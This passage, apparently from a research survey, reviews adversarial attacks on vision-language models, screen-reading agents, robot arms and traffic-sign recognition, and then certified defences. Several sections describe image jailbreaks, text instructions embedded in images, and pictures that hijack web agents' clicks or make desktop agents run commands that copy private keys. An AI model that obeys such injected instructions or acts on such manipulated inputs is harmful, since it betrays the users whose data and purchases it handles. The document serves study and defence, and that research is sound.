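The size of the input also can't explain why some vision-language models are easier to fool than others. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) disrupted the image descriptions of three models by changing each pixel value by at most 0.5 to 1.3 grey levels. They attribute part of the weakness to directions that a layer inside the network almost erases. An attack can push the image's internal representation into these directions, so that less of its content reaches later layers. Qwen2.5-VL had the largest share of such directions and was disrupted most, while Gemma 3 had the smallest share and was disrupted least. Three models are too few to establish the pattern, but these directions are a possible cause of vulnerability unrelated to the number of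 pixels.

### Small inputs that still fail

Go is a useful test because the input is tiny. A board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so a position contains at most 572 bits, while a 32 by 32 colour picture has 43 times as many. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well by ordinary standards. Human experts learned the method and beat KataGo without computer help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences, including repeated adversarial training, and newly trained opponents beat all three.

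So a small, discrete input isn't enough to make a system robust. The result doesn't refute Fort's hypothesis, though. A Go program chooses among at most 362 moves, or 8.5 bits, so its input still has 67 times as many bits as its output. The attacks also steer the game into unusual positions that the program misjudges, rather than making small changes to a position whose right answer stays the same. These attacks show that systems fail under attack for reasons other than closeness in a high-dimensional space, and those reasons would remain if an agent had no camera.

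### Transfer between vision-language models

Carlini and colleagues needed full access to the model for their image attacks, as did Qi for the main experiments. Most attackers of a commercial model don't have that access, so they have to make their images on open models and hope the images also work on the commercial one.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The researchers could always make an image that jailbroke the model they were attacking in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the model had safety training. Making a single image that jailbroke eight models at once took about the same number of steps. This fits Fort's view that images give an attacker far more control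 than they need. But the images had little or no effect on any model they weren't made to attack, even one with the same vision encoder or language model as a model they were made to attack.

Jailbreaks transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models started out identical and one received extra training data, a jailbreak made on one of them raised the other's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. Attacking eight models closely related to a target at once raised the target's score close to its maximum in most cases.

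*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on two hypothetical networks that give the same output for every input, but whose internal vectors are rotated relative to each other. Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks, but a change to the internal vectors of one will usually point in a useless direction in the other. With H numbers per vector and a random rotation, the typical effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. This fraction shrinks as H grows, to 1.2% for H = 4,096, so high dimension protects the target in this case.

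Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like a change to a model's internal vectors, because each model's adapter converts images in its own way, while text acts like ordinary input, because all the models were trained on similar text. As they predicted, text jailbreaks made on two models transferred to other models in the same collection, with success rates from 0% to 100%. For these models, images were the better route for an attacker with full access, while an attacker without it was better off using text.

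Adversarial images do transfer to closed models when the attacker's aim is to make the model misdescribe a picture, rather than to override a refusal. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered images so that several open vision encoders represented them like a chosen target picture, both as a whole and in their parts. They report that this attack consistently beat earlier transfer attacks on open and closed models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7.

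These rates depend on how closely the model's description must match the target's. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) applied a strict threshold of 0.9, and four older attacks scored 0% on all six standard closed models tested. Their average similarity to the target was at most 0.06, so they had barely moved the descriptions toward the target's. The recent rates therefore reflect better attacks as well as the choice of threshold.

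The failures of 2024 and the successes of 2026 are compatible because the attacks had different goals. Vision encoders trained on similar pictures may well use similar features to recognize a dog, so an attacker can exploit this similarity. A jailbreak has to work through the adapter and change how the language model behaves, and adapters have less in common. But the theory of Gupta and colleagues can't be a general rule that adversarial images don't transfer between models, and they tested it only on models with separate adapters. For an agent, a false description of an image may be enough to cause harm, although causing a false description is a different measure of an attack's success from causing the agent to execute a wrong action.

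### Instructions that the model reads correctly

An attacker can also write an instruction in the image, such as to ignore the picture and give a particular answer. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested this with pictures of a tiger. Larger models were generally better at following the embedded instructions, and the open model that did best had 72 billion parameters. The attack works only if a model can read the words and follows them, and larger models tend to be better at both. This suggests that the attack does not rely on poor vision.

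An attack that uses written instructions does not depend on high-dimensional input. A ten-token instruction contains about 156 bits, and it works the same way in an image, on a web page or in an email. The attacker needs no gradients or similar model to practise on, because any model that reads English can read the instruction. Even a classifier that withstood every small pixel change would offer no protection, because it would still read the words correctly. The defence has to lie in how the system treats instructions from untrusted sources.

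The two kinds of attack can look alike to a user, because an attacker can make the writing so faint that a person overlooks it. Asking the model what text the image contains helps to tell them apart, and the tiger experiments included this question as a control. If the model repeats the hidden instruction, it has read the image correctly, and its mistake was to follow the instruction. A model that reports a dog when the image shows a tiger and contains no writing has misclassified the image itself.

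## Attacks on screen-reading agents and robots

An agent that misreads an image causes harm only if the mistake leads to a wrong action. The program that turns the model's output into an action may reject the output or fail to carry it out, so an attack can fool the model and still fail. Recent studies therefore measure outcomes, such as which button the browser clicked, whether a file changed or whether the robot finished its task. The attack success rates they report differ widely, largely because the studies count different things.

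### One altered picture on a web page

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on agents that shop, book rooms and hire tutors on websites. The agent receives a screenshot and a list of clickable items with labels such as A or 3. The model writes a reply, a program extracts the label and the action from it, and the browser clicks.

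The attacker controls one picture on the page, such as a product photo, and may change each of its pixel values by up to 16 grey levels. The attacker can't alter any text, the page's code or the user's request. Han and colleagues computed the changes with white-box access to both the model and the agent's program, then finalized the picture before testing it.

A web page usually changes between visits, so a product labelled 3 today may be labelled 5 tomorrow. An earlier attack aimed at a fixed reply, such as a click on 3, which selects the wrong product once the order changes. Han and colleagues optimised the picture over many arrangements of the page and updated the target label each time. They also ignored the parts of the reply that the agent's program discards, which cut the text they had to control from 88 tokens to about 10. When they did not ignore those parts, average success was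 70.4% instead of 91.9%.

| Agent | New attack | Best earlier image attack | Written instruction on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 90.0% | 16.7% | 6.2% |
| WebVoyager | 85.4% | 17.9% | 5.0% |
| VisualWebArena, with a text outline of the page | 96.2% | 18.4% | 9.6% |
| VisualWebArena, with numbered marks on the screenshot | 95.8% | 16.6% | 4.8% |
| Average | 91.9% | 17.4% | 6.4% |

In all 2,250 test tasks, the agent had completed the task without an attack and chosen something other than the attacker's item, so every successful attack changed its decision. The low success rates for written instructions are weak evidence that images are more effective, because the instruction had one fixed wording while the image was optimised against the model.

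A wrong click usually led to a wrong purchase or booking. With SeeAct, the attack changed the click in 90.0% of tasks, and in 86.9% the agent went on to complete the transaction. Most of the other runs stopped at a login page, a pop-up or a page that failed to load. When the altered picture was irrelevant to the request, the agent chose it at most 3.0% of the time, so a user who wasn't looking for that kind of item probably wouldn't notice the attack.

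Han and colleagues measured these results on the same page arrangements they had used to optimise the picture. On new arrangements, the success rate was 2 to 8 percentage points lower. It also fell from 94.1% to 89.8% when they reworded the user's request.

The attack depended much more on knowing the model. Altered pictures made using one model worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, such as the next version, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models of a different design. The pictures still made the attacker's command more likely in all of these differently designed models, but usually not likely enough for the model to choose it.

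### Defences that mostly disable the agent

Han and colleagues tried several defences. The middle column shows how often the agent still chose correctly when nobody attacked it. Without a defence, this figure is 100% because of how they selected the tasks.

| Defence | Right choice without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
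| Random noise, up to 8 grey levels | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, up to 16 grey levels | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Detector for instructions hidden in text | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Comparison with separate image captions | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Risk check before each action | 100% | 91.9% |

The risk check failed completely because clicking on a product is normal for a shopping agent, and nothing about the click itself shows that the product is the wrong one.

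Han and colleagues also replaced the simple labels with random six-character codes that changed at every step, so the attacker couldn't prepare for them. In a separate shopping test, this cut attack success from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agent's accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 15.9%. With both the random codes and the strong noise, the attack's success rate was still about three-quarters of the agent's success rate on its normal tasks. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from the agent's inability to do its tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that training models to handle random codes might restore their accuracy, but it is unknown whether the protection would remain.

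The results have limited scope. The study tested six open, fairly small models, with at most 34 billion parameters, and no leading commercial models. It also left out agents that click at screen coordinates, as Claude does, instead of choosing from a list. The researchers swapped in the altered picture inside their own browser so that no real customer would see it. A real seller would have to upload the picture, and the website might shrink or compress it. In the JPEG test, compression weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

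### From the model's words to a changed file

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tried the harder task of making an agent that was doing a harmless task on a desktop computer open a terminal and run a damaging command. They used 15 such commands, including ones that copied a private key, changed a settings file or stopped a service. The attack was a 700-by-500-pixel picture on a web page that the agent visited, which would fill 17% of a full-HD screen. Each pixel value could differ from that of an ordinary picture by up to about 32 grey levels. The researchers used white-box access to make a separate picture for each model.

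They ran 600 cases and measured success at three points:

- The model's output contained the attacker's command in 84.5% of cases.
- The agent's program recognised the output as that action in 47.0%.
- The computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%.

| Model | Command in the output | Recognised as an action | Real consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
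| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |

More than half of the 122 successful attacks were on a single model, Qwen3.5-4B, so the average success rate of 20.3% is a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against any particular agent.

Many attacks that succeeded on the first measure failed on the second because the output had the wrong form. Aguvis often wrapped the command in explanations or produced only fragments of it, while EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting. Part of this gap may come from differences in the images rather than from the agent's program. Liu and colleagues optimised the patches on saved screenshots, but a live browser renders, crops and compresses the page slightly differently. They report that some patches produced the full command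 in offline checks but only a stray click on the live page.

Other attacks produced a valid action but failed because the wrong window was active, the steps came in the wrong order or the system didn't allow the change. In the most extreme case, UI-TARS produced the attacker's command every time but never did any damage, because it then clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. The patch had fooled the model completely, so this isn't robustness in any useful sense. A version of UI-TARS that was better at operating a computer might have carried out the command.

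In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted, and then returned to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the program was installed would have thought the task had gone well.

The gap between 91.9% and 20.3% mostly reflects how much the attacker needs from the agent. Han and colleagues had to change which item an agent clicked when it was already about to click one, while Liu and colleagues needed an exact command and a working sequence of actions. Liu's setting still helped the attacker in one respect, because every harmless task also required the agent to open a terminal.

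The patch was also very sensitive to its position. In a separate test of the model's output, the model produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts when the patch was where the researchers had optimised it to work, and in none of 96 attempts across eight other positions. Han and colleagues' picture still worked when moved because they had optimised it for many positions. A defender therefore can't rely on layout changes to break an attack if the attacker has prepared for them.

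### Failures without an attacker

Agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this with *AgentHijack*, a benchmark that happens to share its name with the attack study. They applied each of nine ordinary disturbances to 369 desktop tasks, producing 3,321 tasks. The disturbances included pop-ups, a different screen resolution, overlapping windows, accidental clicks and a lost network connection.

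The best existing agent they tested was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which completed 24.2% of the tasks under normal conditions.

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 24.2% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% |
| Subtitles | 22.8% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% |
| Lost network connection | 22.0% |
| Minimised window | 20.8% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% |
| Login check | 10.5% |
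| Pop-ups | 10.3% |

The average over the nine disturbances is 18.1%. (The paper's figure of 18.7% includes the normal condition.) Pop-ups did more damage than marks or subtitles, and the agent sometimes clicked on them even when the button it needed was fully visible. Some of the other failures aren't really errors of vision, such as failing a login check because the agent doesn't know the password.

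Sun and colleagues then trained an improved agent on disturbed screens and added a second model to detect unexpected changes. This raised the average under disturbance to 22.3%, and the figure with pop-ups from 10.3% to 21.5%. The 128 training tasks came from the same benchmark, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

If a pop-up alone can halve the number of tasks an agent completes, then a study that counts any failed task as a successful attack will include failures that almost any change to the screen would have caused. This problem affects the two studies in which the attacker chose the agent's action much less. An agent is very unlikely to copy a private key by accident, and when Liu and colleagues showed agents harmless patches of the same size in the same place, none triggered the attacker's command.

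### Robot tasks and the harmless patch

Researchers measure most attacks on vision-language-action models by counting failed tasks. But even an unoptimised patch in a robot's view can cause failure, by hiding something useful or by looking unlike anything in the training data. The best evidence for an attack is therefore the difference in failure rate between an optimised patch and an arbitrary one.

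Three studies make this comparison on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) placed a 25-centimetre square patch under the object the robot had to handle. It attacked both ordinary vision-language-action models and world action models, which also predict how the scene will change. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) designed a patch using one model, OpenVLA, and tried it on others. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures instead of coloured noise.

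| Study | Robot model | Attacker's access | No patch | Arbitrary patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | FastWAM | White-box | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | LaWAM | Transfer | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | White-box | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups | Transfer | 98.3% | – | 5.8% |
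| Lu and colleagues | π0 | Transfer | 92.0% | – | 86.0% |
| Han, Yao and colleagues | OpenVLA | White-box | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| Han, Yao and colleagues | OpenVLA | Queries only | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| Han, Yao and colleagues | π0-FAST | Queries only | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% |

An arbitrary patch did more than half as much damage to FastWAM as an optimised one. When tasks depended on where objects were, FastWAM completed 98% of them without a patch and 55% with an arbitrary one. It completed 58% and 49% with the two optimised patches, so optimisation added almost nothing there. LaWAM was far less affected by the arbitrary patch, but the optimised patch harmed it nearly as much as it harmed FastWAM. This is strong evidence that the optimised patch exploits something specific, especially as the researchers hadn't used LaWAM to design it.

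Attacks without white-box access have the most varied results. The patch designed on OpenVLA nearly disabled a retrained version of the same model but hardly affected π0, which has a different design and training data. π0 isn't necessarily more robust, since Han, Yao and colleagues designed patches that stopped a related model, π0-FAST, from completing any task, using queries to the model and observations of its movements. But this took up to 204,800 queries per patch, about 200 times the roughly 1,000 that NIST gives for recent black-box attacks. An attacker could send that many queries to a copy of the model, but the owner of a remote robot would have a good chance of noticing them.

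### Why a patch works on related robots

Lu and colleagues found that the vision features of OpenVLA and its retrained version are closely related, since a single linear map from one to the other explained about 65% of the variation. A patch that pushes features far from their normal values in one model will therefore tend to do the same in the other.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) examines a patch optimised only to make the robot's movements wrong. Inside the vision encoder, the area around the patch came to resemble the robot, while the features at the robot's real position became much weaker. The patch seems to work by misleading the model about where its own arm is. This error would disrupt any task, which may explain why such a patch also works on tasks the attacker never saw.

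Lu and colleagues noticed that some older patches look like a robot's gripper, but they regard this as a weakness because it makes the patch specific to one robot and one model. This is compatible with the view that the resemblance helps, since imitating the arm can help a patch work across tasks and closely related models while limiting its effect on a model with a different vision encoder or a different arm.

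### Choosing what the robot does

Making a robot pick up a knife instead of a cup is more dangerous than making it fail to pick up the cup, because the knife could injure someone. But fewer studies have tested whether an attacker can choose the behaviour than whether an attacker can cause a failure.

Liu, Lin and colleagues found that moving the same patch under a different object changed which object the robot mishandled, without optimising the patch again. The attacker could therefore choose the object but not what the robot did to it.

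Han, Yao and colleagues tried to make robots perform particular movements, such as standing still or moving forward. Their headline success rates count every failed task as a successful attack, so they don't measure how often the robot made the intended movement. The team also reports that a high share of steps matched that movement. In a demonstration, a real Franka arm putting bread into a basket froze when a printed patch came into view, resumed when someone removed the patch, and froze again when it returned. This is good evidence that the patch caused the freezing, but it doesn't give a success rate.

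*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports the clearest case of an attack redirecting a robot to a goal the attacker chose. A small physical robot arm was told to pick up a toy bee. With a printed patch on the wall, it picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older attack method. Without a patch, the arm picked up the bee every time, which indicates that the patch caused the redirection. But with only 15 trials, the new method's true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%, and the results can't establish that it is better than the old one.

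The new method updates the attack as the robot moves. A patch optimised on recordings of normal runs may stop working once the arm leaves its usual path, because the camera then shows scenes that aren't in the recordings. In simulation, patches made with the new method still transferred poorly between variants of one robot model, with success rates of 3% to 12%.

### Printed patches and real arms

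Several papers on robot attacks have columns labelled "physical" that don't involve a physical robot. In the studies by Lu and colleagues and by Han, Yao and colleagues, the label means they designed the patch on a model trained with recordings of real robots and then tested it in simulation. The patch by Lu and colleagues was much weaker in this setting, where the retrained OpenVLA model completed 40.3% of its tasks, compared with 5.8% when the patch came from a model trained in simulation.

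*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports the largest test on a physical robot arm covered here. The attacker saw only the start of a run and had partial access to the OpenVLA model, including which parts of the image it attended to. The researchers mounted an 18-centimetre printed patch facing the camera and ran 50 trials of each task with the patch and 50 without. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls.

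These falls of 60 and 50 percentage points are larger than the average fall from an arbitrary patch in the simulations above, which was at most 33 points for any robot model. But on one group of long tasks, an arbitrary patch alone lowered FastWAM's success by 51 points. The real trials did not include a harmless patch for comparison, so some of the effect may come from putting an unfamiliar board in the workspace.

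In the same paper's simulations, giving the attack only ten frames of a run instead of 30 reduced its average success rate from 81% to 59%. JPEG compression and blur barely reduced it, to 79% and 80%. The attack was also less effective on tasks with short, tightly constrained movements, because the robot could correct small deviations before they mattered. On longer tasks, errors had time to build up. Acting in a loop can therefore help either the defender or the attacker, depending on how long the task lasts.

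Adding cameras to a robot doesn't necessarily make it safer, even though a patch that fools one view could fail in another. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a small adversarial object on two robot models and found that it did more harm when more cameras could see it. The robots' success rate fell by 14% to 19% when one camera could see the object and by 31% to 40% when three could. Wrist cameras were more vulnerable than the overhead camera, probably because the models rely on them more for the task. Extra cameras can help only if some of them can't see the attacker's object and the model gives those views enough weight.

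Researchers have also replaced flat patches with patterned solid objects, which look similar from many angles. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that objects designed in simulation also misled a real Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist.

### How much of the picture the attacker needs

Three studies varied the size of the altered area. The table shows how often their attacks succeeded, where success means changing a web agent's click or making a robot fail its task.

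| Share of the picture | Web agents, up to 16 grey levels | OpenVLA, any change, white-box | OpenVLA-OFT, any change, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.8% | 77% | – |
| 3% | – | – | 20.3% |
| 5% | 85.3% | 99% | 38.5% |
| 7% | – | – | 61.0% |
| 10% | 97.4% | – | 79.3% |

The figures for the web agents come from Han, Li and colleagues, those for OpenVLA from Han, Yao and colleagues, and those for OpenVLA-OFT from Lu and colleagues. In each column, attack success rises steeply with area. These studies don't show whether high dimension is the cause, because none of them compares the same agent at several input resolutions. The dimension of the whole input stayed the same as the area grew. A larger picture gives the attacker more values to change, but it also attracts more of the model's attention and can hide more of the scene.

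The size of the changes also differs greatly between web agents and robots. If a picture covers 5% of a screenshot and every value in it changes by 16 grey levels, the ℓ2 change is the same as changing every value in the screenshot by 3.6 grey levels, slightly more than the 0.25 to 2.5 that usually fool image classifiers. An unrestricted patch of the same relative size can reach the equivalent of 57 grey levels per value, nearly three times the limit Gaziv and colleagues used when they changed what people saw.

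The success of robot patches therefore doesn't follow from the theorems about small perturbations or confirm them. It is evidence that current robot models give too much weight to irrelevant objects in view. A colourful square on the table doesn't usually make a person put down a cup, so a better model should be able to ignore it too.

### Road signs and commercial vehicles

Attacks on traffic-sign recognition have a longer history, and they are the main case here where researchers have tested commercial products. An attacker may want to hide a real sign, such as a stop sign, or make the car detect one that isn't there.

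*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of physical attacks on the commercial sign-recognition systems in real cars. Some attacks from earlier academic work succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions of particular systems, but they didn't carry over to others, and overall success was much lower than results on academic models had suggested.

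One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember where they have seen a sign. Suppose a car remembers a sign once it has recognised it, and an attack hides the sign in 95% of camera frames. If the car sees the sign in 20 frames and the chances are independent, the attack hides it in all of them only 36% of the time. The other 64% of the time, the car recognises the sign in at least one frame and remembers it. Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring ones look alike, so the attack would succeed more often than this. But a success rate measured on single images can still greatly overstate how often an attack would work against a system with memory.

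Memory can also help an attacker. If the system stores a sign after detecting it in a single frame, a fake sign that fools it in only 5% of frames would enter memory 64% of the time under the same assumptions. Requiring detections in several frames would make fake signs harder to plant but real signs easier to hide.

Distance is another obstacle. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a 60-centimetre sign is about 100 pixels wide at 10 metres and only 20 at 50 metres. Fine patterns blur together at 50 metres, so the attacker needs a design that works at both scales. Viewing angle also distorts the pattern, and printing and lighting change its colours. Attackers can simulate many of these changes during optimisation, as most of the robot studies did, but the pattern then has to work under many conditions at once.

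Laboratory tests may not cover the full range of driving conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that attacks kept some of their effect on academic models when altered signs were printed and photographed from several distances and angles. The signs were printed on A4 paper, so they were much smaller than real ones. At 5 metres, a print 21 centimetres wide looks about as large as a 60-centimetre sign at 14 metres, a distance that leaves a driver little time to react.

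## What can be guaranteed for an agent that acts on what it sees

A robot that has withstood every adversarial patch tried so far may still fail against the next one. Only a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, can rule that out, and only for the inputs and attack sizes it covers. Researchers can now certify image classifiers with more than a billion parameters, but mostly against changes of one or two grey levels. Very few certificates cover a whole task, from the first camera frame to the last movement.

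### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into one that comes with certificates. It adds bell-curve noise of size σ to every value of an image, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times and outputs the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives. If a noisy copy gets the most common answer with probability at least p, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

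R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output.

An attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the same answer on a share p of the original cloud, the one whose share falls the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share after a shift of length s is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), so every classifier in this group keeps at least that share. This bound stays above one half as long as s is below R. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it works for any size and design.

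The same formula earlier gave an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error. The two results are compatible because the certificate covers the majority vote over noisy copies of the original photograph, not the classifier's answer on each individual copy.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly, shifts each value by 0.76 grey levels on a 224 by 224 picture and by 0.12 on a full-HD screenshot. The noise has a typical size of 128 grey levels, which is 167 times the change it protects against on the smaller picture.

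Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and counted how many of 500 test images got a correct answer with a certificate.

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Same change per value at 224 × 224 | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 grey levels | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 grey levels | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 grey levels | 19% | 57% |
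| 3.0 | 2.0 grey levels | 12% | 44% |

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated. Estimating it from 100,000 noisy copies of an image took 110 seconds per image, and each resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Producing an answer without a radius took only 0.15 seconds, using 100 copies.

### How smoothing scales with dimension

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change all d input values by up to ε at once, so smoothing has to certify an ℓ2 radius of ε√d. For a budget of one grey level and p = 0.99, the noise must have a typical size of 24 grey levels on a 32 by 32 picture, 167 on a 224 by 224 picture and 1,072 on a full-HD screenshot, which is more than four times the range from black to white.

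A different kind of noise can't avoid this growth. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) requires the guarantee to hold for every possible classifier, so the noise must hide the attacker's shift well enough that no classifier can reliably detect it. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows shifts of length ε√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, and the noise must be large enough to hide all of them. The paper concludes that the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for 99% of the input values. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) likewise finds that, when the noise in each value is independent, bell-curve noise is essentially the best choice as d grows.

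Blum and colleagues proved how fast the required noise must grow with the number of pixels, but the constants in their bound are loose. To guarantee an answer against changes of one grey level per pixel in a 224 by 224 picture, when the top answer leads by 98 percentage points, their bound requires noise of only about two grey levels, while Gaussian smoothing uses 167. Their theorem also covers only methods that treat the classifier as a black box, so a proof that uses the network's weights could give a stronger guarantee.

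Cohen and colleagues had already pointed out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 photograph gives a 56 by 56 photograph with a quarter of the noise. The larger photograph can therefore tolerate four times as much noise, so its certified ℓ2 radius can be four times as large. Since √d also grows fourfold, the certified change per value stays the same, and higher resolution does no harm when the budget is a fixed MSE.

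This helps less with screenshots, because averaging blocks of pixels erases letter strokes that may be only one or two pixels wide. In the browser study by Han, Li and colleagues, noise of up to 16 grey levels cut an agent's correct choices to 58.5%. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would certify an ℓ2 radius of only 0.084 at p = 0.99. An attacker who changes every value by 16 grey levels in a picture that fills 5% of a full-HD screenshot makes an ℓ2 change of 35, about 400 times that radius.

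### Proofs that use the network's weights

Exact verification determines whether any input change within the budget alters a network's answer. Bound-based verification is faster but can be inconclusive. It calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value, and succeeds if the final ranges guarantee that the correct label scores highest.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how these ranges become too wide. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each result lies between −2 and 2. If the next neuron adds them, simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4, although the sum is 2x₁ and can't go beyond ±2. Better methods track how each neuron depends on the original inputs, which avoids this error but takes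 more memory.

Exact methods also split the problem into two cases for each undecided ReLU neuron, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Fifty undecided neurons produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current test problems. The largest image classifier is VGG16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, so its inclusion doesn't show that anyone can prove robustness to changes across the whole picture. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly,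 and the perturbation budget is one grey level. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as the largest of these transformers.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. For CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to eight grey levels, the best such network in the competition report has a certified accuracy of 35.5% and classifies 57.2% of unaltered images correctly. At two grey levels, certified accuracy rises to 66.0%. The record for robust accuracy at eight grey levels is 75.28%, but that is only the share of images still classified correctly under a standard set of attacks. Even on networks trained for verification, the winning tool failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

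Verification tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, though only one for the winner, which settled 3,164 problems. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, which can change the answer for inputs very close to a boundary.

Another approach is to design a network so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the correct label's score is far enough ahead of the others, a small change to the image can't alter the prediction, and one run of the network is enough to certify this. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, it improved certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this kind. Size alone no longer prevents this guarantee,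 but an operator can't add it to an existing vision-language model, because that model's layers can increase the distance between inputs.

### Masks against patches

Patch certificates don't depend on how many pixels a patch contains or how much those pixels change. PatchCleanser, the defence many of them build on, masks parts of the image, placing the masks so that any patch up to a given size fits under at least one of them.

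Suppose that a classifier labels an image correctly under every pair of masks. The attacker then adds a patch somewhere.

1. The mask that hides the patch gives the correct label, so if all single masks agree, their answer is correct.
2. If a mask gives a wrong label, the defence adds each of the other masks in turn. One of them hides the patch, which restores the correct label and exposes the disagreement.
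3. The mask that hides the patch passes the same test, because its answer stays correct whichever mask the defence adds.

*CertMask* (2025) tests certificates of this kind on ImageNet for patches covering 1% to 3% of the picture. The certificates require the classifier to recognise partly hidden objects, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images for two networks, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by at most 2.4 percentage points. Each certificate took 666 runs of the classifier, which matches one run for each of 36 single masks and 630 pairs of masks.

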